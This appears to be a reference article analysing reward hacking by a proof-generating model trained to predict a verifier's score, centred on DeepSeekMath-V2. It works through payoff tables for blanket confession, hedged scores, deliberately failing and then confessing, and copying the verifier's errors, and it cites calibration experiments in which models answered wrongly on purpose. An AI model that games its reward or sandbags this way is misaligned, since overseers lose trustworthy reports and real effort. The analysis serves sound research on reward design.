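# Degenerate strategies under rewards for agreeing with a proof verifier

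## How a proof generator comes to be rewarded for judging its own proof

A proof generator is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and then judges them. Developers train some of these models using a verifier, a second language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. The generator earns reward when the verifier scores its proof highly. In some schemes it also earns reward for predicting that score correctly, even when the score is low.

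The reward for correct predictions is meant to teach a generator to notice when its own proof is wrong. But a generator can predict perfectly without that skill by writing nonsense and labeling it as nonsense. This is a degenerate strategy, meaning a way to get reward without the proving or self-judging ability that the reward is meant to teach.

### Proofs have no answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, some procedure turns the answer into a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model so that answers like the high-reward ones become more likely. If the model happens to produce a shortcut that earns a high reward, training makes that shortcut more common, even if the model didn't plan it.

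For problems with a short final answer, the model's answer can be checked against an answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method simple but brittle, since a model may solve the problem but write the answer in a form that doesn't match the key. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the method took language models from poor results to near-perfect ones on some answer-only competitions within a year. The model presented in that paper is the leading example of a generator rewarded for judging its own proofs.

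Grading a proof requires checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. Comparing the last line with an answer key doesn't work, because the question already contains the conclusion. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, every attempt ends with that statement, whether or not the proof is valid. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model can reach it through bad logic or through errors that happen to cancel. Shao and colleagues report that models trained to match answer keys still often write invalid proofs, and then often declare them valid.

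Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, gives exact verdicts, but a prose proof must first be translated into that language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe this translation as difficult and requiring expert-level effort. Translation also adds its own failures. They had a model write prose and Lean side by side, then had a second model audit samples of the steps that Lean rejected. Where the problem seemed to lie in the handling of Lean, the auditor found the mathematics sound in 77 to 93 percent of cases. A generator rewarded only by Lean would therefore lose reward for a good deal of correct mathematics.

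Human graders could grade the proofs, but slowly. PRM800K, a widely used set of graded solutions, took about 800,000 step labels, even though the solutions were short and the problems had final answers. So developers pay experts to score a limited number of proofs, train a verifier to reproduce their scores, and use it to grade all later proofs.

### A toy proof and its score

The verifier's mark is the proof score. In Shao and colleagues' scheme, a proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

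Take the claim that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, and suppose a generator submits this:

> Multiplying both sides of x + 1/x ≥ 2 by x gives x² + 1 ≥ 2x, which is the same as (x − 1)² ≥ 0. A square is never negative, so the claim holds.

The algebra is correct and the claim is true, but the argument runs backwards. It assumes the claim and derives a true statement, which proves nothing because a false assumption can also lead to a true statement (squaring both sides of 1 = −1 gives 1 = 1). The proof can be fixed in one line by expanding (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and dividing by x, which is allowed because x is positive. A reasonable verifier would point out the missing reversal and give 0.5. A lenient one might give 1 and a severe one 0, and neither would be absurd, so the score is a judgment even for a three-sentence proof.

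### Why the generator should grade itself

Models trained only on answer keys grade their own work badly. In *FABSVer*, a paper on short-answer mathematics, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that such models are usually overconfident and take their own wrong solutions to be right. Shao and colleagues saw the same problem with full proofs. When their generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

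A good judge makes a prover much more useful. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called Rethlas in which one agent writes a proof, another referees it, and they repeat this until the referee reports no critical errors and no gaps. The referee starts afresh on each submission and never sees how the proof was produced. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia works similarly. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that a model recognizes flaws it overlooked while writing when verification is a separate step. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long train of thought may lend misleading support to its own conclusion.

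A judge also lets a system give up on a problem. On one set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions for fewer than 60 percent of the problems, and more than 82 percent of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues consider the admissions of failure a key feature because they saved time for the mathematicians working with Aletheia.

Rethlas and Aletheia separate writing a proof from judging it. A generator that can judge its own work needs fewer separate components. It can revise a draft until it finds nothing more to fix, and when it has written many drafts of the same proof, it can use its own scores to choose which one to submit. Shao and colleagues use their generator in both ways. Pan and colleagues point out that self-judging also saves model runs in training, because several separate checks on every solution multiply the number of runs, whereas a model that writes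 its solution and verdict in one pass adds none.

### Paying for the self-assessment

The self-assessment is the critique and predicted score that the generator attaches to its own proof. The self-assessment reward is the part of the training reward that grows as the predicted score approaches the verifier's. Suppose the generator writes that every step of the toy proof above is valid and predicts a score of 1, but the verifier gives 0.5. The generator receives some of the self-assessment reward, and would have received all of it by predicting 0.5, without improving the proof.

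The generator is deliberately rewarded for judging its own proof, because a reward only for good proofs would give it no reason to admit that a proof is bad. In the short-answer scheme of Pan and colleagues, a correct solution earns 1 with a correct verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one, while a wrong solution that the model rightly calls wrong earns 0.25. This smaller reward teaches the model to judge its own work, but a model can also collect it by failing on purpose and reporting the failure.

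The generator's predicted score can match the verifier's even when its critique is wrong. For example, the generator might predict 0.5 for the toy proof, claiming that the inequality fails at x = 1, where both sides actually equal 2. To catch this, some schemes add a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws named in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues instruct their meta-verifier to count a critique that finds no flaws as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors, so missed flaws can be caught only if the predicted score differs from the verifier's.

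The rewards then go into a training method, often GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread, and reinforces the above-average answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's worth is entirely relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so if they all earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. If a problem is so hard that every proof in the group scores 0, the proof scores do not distinguish the answers, and the model can learn only from differences in the self-assessments.

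In statistics, a scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if stating one's true belief maximizes the expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest, and use weather forecasts to show how much trouble an appealing but improper rule can cause. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied proper rules to language models in question answering and short-answer mathematics. Their model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that takes the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

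A predicted proof score must be one of three marks, none of which is a probability. A generator that assigns a 50% chance to its proof being perfect and a 50% chance to its being worthless cannot report that. A mark of 0.5 would mean that the proof has minor errors, an outcome to which the generator assigns no probability.

### Three things that "agreement" can mean

Three things can vary separately: whether the generator's self-score matches the verifier's score, whether it matches the truth (the score a careful expert would give on the same scale), and whether the proof is good. If an expert would give the toy proof 0.5 as written, it shows how some of these can hold without the others.

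| Proof | Expert | Verifier | Self-score | Matches verifier | Matches truth | Good proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the missing line added | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| As written | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| As written | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| As written | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no | yes | no |

The self-assessment reward depends on nothing in the table except the match between the generator's predicted score and the verifier's score. When the verifier gives a 1 to a proof that deserves 0.5, a generator that predicts 1 gets the full self-assessment reward, and one that predicts 0.5 gets less.

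*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general form of this problem in a thought experiment. A model is trained to answer questions about what is happening in a guarded room, and humans supply the training answers from camera footage. Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model has worked out about the room, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human would believe after watching the footage. Both do equally well in training as long as the humans make no mistakes. Once the humans make one, training favors the simulator because it copies the mistake. The self-assessment reward has the same structure, with the verifier in place of the humans.

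The verifier's error rate therefore matters a good deal, and it is high on full proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems and had both experts and strong general-purpose models judge them. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted about 27 percent of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62 percent. When the models also had to give the right reasons, their average success at rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12 points, so some of the correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete criticism. These figures probably overstate the error on everyday proofs, since Kong and colleagues kept the cases on which a verifier's repeated readings disagreed. A verifier that they trained on expert annotations did better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 82.1 out of 100, but it still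 made many mistakes that a proof generator could learn to copy.

Using a different verifier may not remove these errors. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all mislabeled the same 26 proofs in a 200-proof benchmark built by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. In some of these cases the benchmark's own label may be wrong, since the labels come from Lean and a reviewing model, but it would be surprising if that were true of all 26.

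### Four degenerate strategies

Each of these collects self-assessment reward and gives up something in the table above.

- Blanket confession means declaring every proof flawed, whatever its quality. It sacrifices the match with the truth on the good proofs (and usually the match with the verifier there too), which costs little while good proofs are rare.
- A hedged verdict is a middle score given to limit the loss from being wrong, when the middle score is not the likely one. It sacrifices an exact match with both the verifier and the truth in return for never being far from either.
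- Work made easy to judge is a proof whose score is simple to predict, and its extreme is deliberate failure, a bad or empty answer given on purpose so that a low self-score is certain to be right. It sacrifices the good proof and can keep both matches intact.
- A critique fitted to the verifier's preferences names the flaws that this particular verifier tends to name and predicts the score it tends to give. It keeps the match with the verifier and sacrifices the match with the truth wherever the verifier is mistaken.

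Verifiers have a related failing, the constant verdict, in which they give everything the same score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues guarded against this when they trained a verifier to label proofs step by step. If a proof contains both sound and unsound steps, the verifier earns nothing for its labels by marking every step correct or every step incorrect. If a verifier does give a constant verdict, its score is trivial to predict, and a generator can collect the full self-assessment reward without checking its own proof.

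A more accurate verifier would make fewer mistakes for the generator to copy when it fits its critique to the verifier's judgments. It would not stop the generator from failing deliberately, because the verifier is already right to give an empty proof a 0.

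## DeepSeekMath-V2: what each strategy earns under its reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Shao and colleagues trained it with a self-assessment reward because their generator tended to overrate its own proofs. The generator could repair a proof after the verifier identified the flaws, but it didn't find them by itself.

DeepSeekMath-V2 gives the exact formula for its reward, which is enough to calculate what an honest generator and a degenerate one would each earn. The paper does not include that calculation, so the rewards, thresholds and worked training groups below are this reference's own. They describe what the formula rewards, which may differ from what the trained model does.

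### The formula

For each proof with its self-assessment, the generator receives:

> reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)
>
> self-assessment reward = (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × meta-score

The format factor is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 if the self-score is exact, 0.5 if it is one step off, and 0 if a perfect proof is scored as worthless or a worthless one as perfect. The meta-score, which is the meta-verifier's mark for the critique, is also 0, 0.5 or 1. A single trained model scores both the proof and the critique, using a different prompt for each.

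Shao and colleagues at first rewarded the verifier only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. To fix this, they had experts grade the verifier's critiques as well, trained a meta-verifier on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the resulting meta-score. On held-out proofs, the average meta-score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate. The generator's self-assessment reward also includes the meta-score as a factor.

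The meta-verifier scores each critique using a written rubric. A critique gets 0 if every flaw it names is unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the named flaws are real or if it names none, but this drops to 0.5 if the critique contains misstatements or gives the proof a score that doesn't fit the flaws it lists.

Take the toy proof from the previous section, which argues for x + 1/x ≥ 2 backwards, and suppose the verifier gives it 0.5. On a literal reading of the rubric, four different self-assessments would earn these totals:

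| Self-assessment of the toy proof | Self-score | Meta-score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the argument runs backwards | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Finds no flaws | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Admits to minor problems but names none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Objects that multiplying by x might flip the inequality (it can't, since x is positive) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

Inventing a flaw earns the least, even though the predicted score is correct. A generator that has reason to doubt its proof but can't locate the flaw would earn more by calling the proof perfect than by naming the wrong flaw. On a proof that scores 0, naming the real flaw while predicting 0 earns 0.24, a vague admission earns 0.12, and an invented flaw earns nothing, the same as a false claim of success.

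So the meta-verifier removes the reward for made-up confessions and halves it for vague ones. It probably does less to discourage petty confessions. The middle score is for proofs that omit details, and almost every proof omits some, so a complaint about a skipped routine step is hard to reject as unfounded.

### The prompt and the training loop

The generator's prompt contains the verifier's marking scheme. Shao and colleagues included it so that the model could maximize its reward by reasoning about its reward function, rather than by blind trial and error as in ordinary training. The same reasoning can also lead the model to a shortcut, although the prompt doesn't mention the weights 0.76 and 0.24.

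The prompt tells the generator to look for problems in its solution, fix as many as it can, and give itself a 1 only if it fails to find any. It may report any problems it can't fix. The worst response, according to the prompt, is a wrong solution presented as correct, and the prompt warns: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Under the reward formula, the generator loses the 0.24 it would have earned by accurately reporting that the solution was wrong. The prompt also asks for a faithful evaluation, but it has no warning against calling a good proof bad.

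In each round of training, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, then trained a copy of it, the generator, to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the skills of verifying and writing proofs. They made this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning (training a model further on those of its own outputs that pass a filter).

A stronger generator writes proofs whose flaws are harder to find, so the verifier needs new labeled examples in every round. Shao and colleagues eventually automated this labeling. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof. Each critique that reports a flaw is then checked by several meta-verifications, and the majority result decides whether it is upheld. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score are upheld, the proof is labeled with that score. If no reported flaw is upheld, the label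 is 1. Any other proof is sent to human experts or discarded. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

Labeling each proof with the lowest score that holds up should make the verifier stricter from round to round. It would then give fewer proofs a 1, and the generator's success rate on a given problem would fall unless its proofs improved as quickly. Most of the degenerate strategies become worthwhile when that success rate is low, as the rewards calculated below show.

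The verifier stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator can improve its agreement with the verifier only by changing its own output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later setup in which the model that produces the answers also serves as the reward model for tasks that are hard to check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering jointly. The stated benefit is robust scoring with few human annotations. If a developer added a reward for agreement to such a setup, the model could also raise its agreement by becoming a more predictable judge.

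### The nine payoffs

With three possible proof scores and three possible self-scores, there are nine outcomes. If the meta-score is always 1, they pay as follows:

| Verifier's proof score | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For example, a proof that scores 0.5 brings in 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, and an exact self-score adds 0.24, which makes 0.62.

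In every row, the accurate self-score earns the highest reward, so the formula rewards honesty about a finished proof. Proof quality counts for more than honesty, however. A perfect proof earns at least 0.76, while a proof with minor errors earns at most 0.62. The proof with minor errors still earns at least 0.38 if its critique gets a meta-score of 0, and a worthless proof earns at most 0.24.

The top left cell, a perfect proof that the generator correctly calls perfect, has the highest reward. Shao and colleagues likewise write that the highest rewards come from correct proofs whose rigor the generator recognizes. But the generator can't freely choose its cell, because it has to score its own proof before it gets the verifier's score, and on a hard problem it may have little chance of writing the perfect proof that the top row requires.

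### Claiming, confessing and telling the difference

Suppose the verifier scores each proof either 0 or 1 and, for now, that the meta-score is always 1. Let p be the generator's success rate on a problem, the share of its proofs that score 1.

A generator that always claims success earns 1 when its proof is good and 0 when it isn't, so its average reward is p, the probability that the proof is good. A generator that gives every proof a self-score of 0 earns 0.76 when the proof is good and 0.24 when it isn't, an average of 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.52p. A generator with perfect self-judgment earns 1 for each good proof and 0.24 for each bad one, an average of 0.24 + 0.76p.

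| Success rate p | Always claims success | Blanket confession | Perfect self-judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Always calling the proof flawed earns more than always claiming it is correct whenever p is below 0.5. Both strategies earn the same reward for the proof itself, so the comparison depends only on which verdict is right more often, and below 0.5 that verdict is "flawed." Reducing the weight on self-assessment would therefore not change the threshold.

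On hard problems, a generator that judges its own proofs perfectly earns little more than one that always says its proof is flawed. The difference is 0.24p, where p is the success rate. At p = 0.1, the generator would have to learn to identify the one good proof in ten to gain 0.024, out of a maximum reward of 1. Switching from always saying its proof is correct to always saying it is flawed gains 0.19 and requires no judgment.

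On easy problems, by contrast, a generator loses reward if it marks its proof as wrong. But it can still judge its proofs without reading them, by estimating how hard each problem is and marking its proofs as wrong on the hard ones and correct on the easy ones. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.1 and half have 0.9, this policy earns 0.596 on average, compared with 0.620 for perfect self-judgment. A model can therefore earn almost all of the available reward by learning which problems it tends to fail.

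A realistic meta-score lowers the reward for blanket confession. If confessions on failed proofs receive an average meta-score of m, blanket confession beats claiming only when p is below m/(1 + m). This threshold is 0.5 for m = 1 and one third for m = 0.5. If the generator invents all its flaws, m and the threshold are both 0, so it never gains by confessing. The meta-score doesn't affect the reward for a false confession on a perfect proof, because the self-score of 0 already makes the self-assessment reward 0. The generator still receives the 0.76 for the proof.

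### Failing on purpose

A generator that fails on purpose gets the payoff in the bottom right cell of the payoff table. For the inequality above, it could write "Every positive number is at least 2, so x + 1/x ≥ 2." It could then point out that the first claim is false for x = 1 and predict a score of 0. The verifier gives 0, the meta-verifier finds that the flaw is real and correctly described, and the generator earns 0.24 every time.

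A model that fails on purpose and confesses would earn more by trying. If it makes an honest attempt and then confesses to failure whether or not the attempt worked, it earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average, where p is the chance that the attempt works, as long as its critique names the flaws perfectly. This is never less than the 0.24 for failing on purpose. The extra 0.52p arises because an unexpected success gains 0.76 for the proof and loses only the 0.24 for the self-assessment. Deliberate failure could earn more only if the self-assessment weight were larger than the proof weight. The next section covers experiments in which models do answer wrongly on purpose under other rewards.

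The weights protect against deliberate failure only if the generator can describe its accidental flaws as well as its planted ones, and with hard proofs it often can't. Kong and colleagues report that errors in difficult proofs are often plausible and intricate, and that only some verification attempts find the critical one. Their own procedure checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight. A generator that makes such an error by accident may correctly report that its proof fails but identify the wrong step, whereas it knows exactly where a planted error is.

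So let a confession of a real but subtle flaw earn an average meta-score m below 1, while a confession of a planted flaw still earns 1. An honest attempt followed by a confession now earns

> 0.76p + 0.24m(1 − p)

and deliberate failure earns 0.24. Deliberate failure is the better choice when

> p < 0.24(1 − m) / (0.76 − 0.24m)

| Average meta-score for subtle flaws (m) | Deliberate failure pays more when p is below |
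|---|---|
| 1 | never |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.32 |

The comparison so far is with a generator that reports failure after every attempt. A generator that always judges correctly whether its proof worked, but explains its failures imperfectly, would earn more. With m = 0.5, it would still earn more by failing deliberately when p is below about 0.14.

Nobody has published m for DeepSeekMath-V2's confessions. The closest figure is the verifier's average meta-score of 0.96. At that value, the threshold would be a success rate of about 0.02, so deliberate failure would make sense only on problems the model almost never solves. But the average includes sound proofs, where a critique can score 1 by finding no flaws, so m is probably lower for subtle flaws.

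A penalty on long answers would make deliberate failure more attractive. Even with perfectly named flaws, the honest attempt's advantage is only 0.52p, or about 0.01 at a success rate of 0.02. A short planted failure would earn more if the penalty took more than that from a long attempt. This could matter in practice, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 and a reduced length penalty.

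### When every proof in a group fails

The average payoffs don't show how strongly GRPO reinforces each strategy, because GRPO compares each proof only with the others in its group, which are all for the same problem. The strength of reinforcement depends on the proof's advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* originally defined as the proof's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

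A problem may be so hard that the verifier gives 0 to all 16 proofs in a group. If four of the proofs come with a confession that names real flaws and the other twelve come with a claim of success, each of the four earns 0.24 and each of the twelve earns 0. The mean reward is then 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.104, so each confession has an advantage of 0.18/0.104, or about +1.73, and each claim has −0.06/0.104, or about −0.58.

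The weight of 0.24 has no effect on these numbers, because it multiplies both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation, and it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Shao and colleagues made the self-assessment a minor part of the reward, but on a problem where every proof fails, it is the only part that varies, so it alone determines the advantages.

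Other groups show how unusual this is:

| Group of 16 proofs | Correct, claimed as correct | Failed, confessed | Failed, claimed as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, 4 confess | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 correct, none confess | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 4 confess | +3.53 | +0.47 | −0.49 |

GRPO reinforces a confession on a problem where no attempt succeeds exactly as much as it reinforces a correct proof on a problem where a quarter of attempts succeed. One correct proof in the group cuts the advantage of confessing from 1.73 to 0.47.

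Groups in which every proof succeeds push in the opposite direction. If four of 16 perfect proofs come with false confessions, those four earn 0.76 and the rest earn 1, so the confessions get an advantage of −1.73 and the accurate claims get +0.58. Whether training makes the generator confess more therefore depends on how many problems of each kind are in the training set. Shao and colleagues drew their training problems from 17,503 contest problems, prioritizing mathematical olympiads and national team selection tests. They don't report how many of these their generator failed on every attempt.

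Once a generator has learned to admit that its proofs are flawed on problems it can't solve, the meta-score determines which of its answers get more reward. Suppose 15 proofs in a group of 16 are honest attempts with subtle flaws, and their admissions get a meta-score of 0.5, for a reward of 0.12 each. The sixteenth contains a deliberately planted flaw and gets a reward of 0.24. Its advantage is +3.87 and each honest attempt's is −0.26, so training makes the honest attempts less likely.

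If all 16 confessions are equally good, their scores differ only because the meta-verifier is inconsistent, and the division magnifies those differences too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that dividing by the standard deviation turns even very small differences into advantages of ordinary size when a reward is both fine-grained and noisy. In an experiment on tasks without checkable answers, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's answers.

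Liu, Chen and colleagues had already proposed dropping the division in their paper on short-answer mathematics, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers fail or nearly all succeed. They also objected to a second division in GRPO, which divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. Among answers with a positive advantage, the short ones then get larger updates. A planted failure of a few lines would therefore be reinforced more than a long attempt that ends in an equally good confession.

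DeepSeekMath-V2 may not have used the division by standard deviation. The paper says only that training used GRPO, and cites *DeepSeekMath*, whose formula includes the division. Days later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* gave the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation (it kept the division by length). With this version, the four confessors on the hopeless problem get +0.18 each and the twelve claimers get −0.06. Four correct proofs out of 16 would get +0.75 each, about four times as much as the confessors. The generator can still learn only confession from a hopeless problem, but it learns it at the strength that the weight of 0.24 was meant to set.

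Omitting the division has drawbacks in other settings. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, the model's calls became just as correct, but it failed to learn the format. They prefer to normalize each reward separately and then apply the weights. On the hopeless problem, this would restore the weight of 0.24, giving the confessors about +0.42 and the claimers about −0.14 before a further rescaling across the whole training batch.

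They also found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. For a generator facing olympiad problems, admitting failure is surely easier than finding a proof. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only after the model has met the hard objective. Here that would mean rewarding the self-assessment only when the proof is good, so the model couldn't earn that reward by always confessing failure or by failing on purpose. But it would also remove any reward for admitting that a proof is wrong, which Shao and colleagues introduced the self-assessment term to encourage.

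### What the trained model did

Shao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their generator really can judge its own proofs.

Shao and colleagues tested the generator on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The generator made 32 independent attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it wrote a proof with a self-assessment, then revised it until it gave itself a 1 or reached the limit on rounds, which was at most eight. Shao and colleagues then used the generator's own scores to pick one proof per problem. The picked proofs scored much higher than the average of the 32 attempts, and that average rose substantially with a higher limit on rounds.

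This is good evidence against blanket confession, because if the generator gave every proof the same self-score, choosing by self-score would be no better than choosing at random. It is also evidence that the generator does more than estimate how hard the problem is, because all 32 proofs in each comparison answer the same problem. A generator that failed on purpose would hardly have improved with more rounds.

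The test is much less sensitive to occasional false confession. Suppose 8 of the 32 proofs are good, and the generator wrongly reports flaws in 6 of those 8 while correctly reporting flaws in all 24 bad ones. The two proofs with a self-score of 1 are both good, so the test still selects a good proof. A false claim of success does more damage here because it can give a bad proof the top self-score.

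The scores in this test were majority votes over 32 readings by DeepSeek's own final verifier. So the test shows only that the generator scores its own work as the verifier does, which is what the reward trained it to do.

The other kind of evidence comes from human experts, who graded the system's top proof for each of the hardest problems. To produce these proofs, Shao and colleagues ran a larger search that kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, the generator typically identified the genuine issues in its proofs.

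A model that had given up on proving things could not get results like these. The candid reports also suggest that the generator's confessions on the hardest problems were specific and mostly true, which is what the meta-score should produce. But Shao and colleagues don't count these confessions, and they describe only the problems that the system failed to solve. Finding false confessions would require counting how often the generator called good proofs flawed, and they don't report that rate for the test problems or for training.

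DeepSeekMath-V2 also doesn't report an ablation, a second training run without the self-assessment term to compare with the first. One would help because the generator in each round started as a copy of the verifier, which was already trained to find flaws in proofs. Some of the generator's ability to judge its own work may have come from that training, and the published results don't show how much the self-assessment term, with its weight of 0.24, added.

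## Answering wrongly on purpose: experiments with confidence rewards

Under DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, failing on purpose raises the expected reward only on problems the model almost never solves, and nobody has reported that the trained model does it. Other rewards favor deliberate failure on a large share of problems, and models trained on them have learned to fail. This evidence comes from experiments on question answering and short-answer mathematics, not full proofs. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model states a confidence between 0 and 1 in place of the score a proof generator would predict.

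### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues call their method, which uses the Brier score as its penalty, RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model that states a confidence of q earns

> reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64.

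A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 has no squared error at all, so a model might give up right answers to escape the penalty. Damani and colleagues proved that it can't come out ahead this way. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability that the answer is right.
- Among answers with truthfully stated confidence, the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

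The second part follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability p and it honestly states p as its confidence. Its squared error is (1 − p)² when it is right and p² when it is wrong, which averages p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0, which is never more than p².

The proof requires a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the first of these grows without limit as q approaches 0. An honest attempt with a 1 in 100 chance of success gains 0.01 on average from being right and loses about 0.056 to the penalty, so the model does better by failing on purpose. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 6 would fix that case. But at a 1 in 1,000 chance,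 the average penalty is nearly eight times the chance of success, and the ratio keeps growing as the chance shrinks, so no fixed reward is large enough for every case. With the squared penalty, the average loss is p(1 − p), which is always smaller than the average gain of p.

The theorem held up in the paper's own experiments. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. It answered 62.1 percent correctly, against 63.0 percent for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

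### Doubling the penalty

Whether a model can earn more reward by failing depends on the size of the penalty. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition that prevents this, then trained models on rewards that violate it. They call it confidence reward hacking when a model answers wrongly, or declines to answer, so that its confidence will be accurate.

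Their simplest violation doubles RLCR's squared penalty. A model that has probability p of being correct, and honestly reports p as its confidence, then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. In that range, a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 is better rewarded because it still earns 0.

| Chance of being right (p) | Honest attempt, single penalty | Honest attempt, doubled penalty | Deliberate failure, either penalty |
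|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

The doubled penalty is still a proper scoring rule, so once a model has settled on an answer, it does best by stating its true confidence. But it can do better by choosing an answer it can be certain about, and on a hard question the only answers it can be certain about are ones it knows are wrong. Between p = 0 and p = 0.25, the honest reward even falls as the model's ability improves.

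### Three conditions and a test

To cover all rewards of this kind, Tan and colleagues write f(c) for the payment when the model is right with stated confidence c, and g(c) for the payment when it is wrong. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². They consider a reward safe from hacking if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** As c rises, f(c) rises and g(c) falls, so confidence helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong.
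- **Proper scoring.** If the model is right with probability p, then p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is largest at c = p.
- **Best effort.** The honest reward, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), rises with p, so a model that states its confidence truthfully always gains by becoming more likely to be right.

A weaker version of the definition permits ties. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one satisfies this version because it never rewards a wrong answer, but it gives no incentive to report confidence honestly.

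Their Theorem 1 turns the weak conditions into a test that a developer can apply to a formula before training anything. For smooth f and g, the reward passes if and only if

> f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1,
>
> this common value, h(c), is never positive, and
>
> f(0⁺) ≥ g(0⁺),

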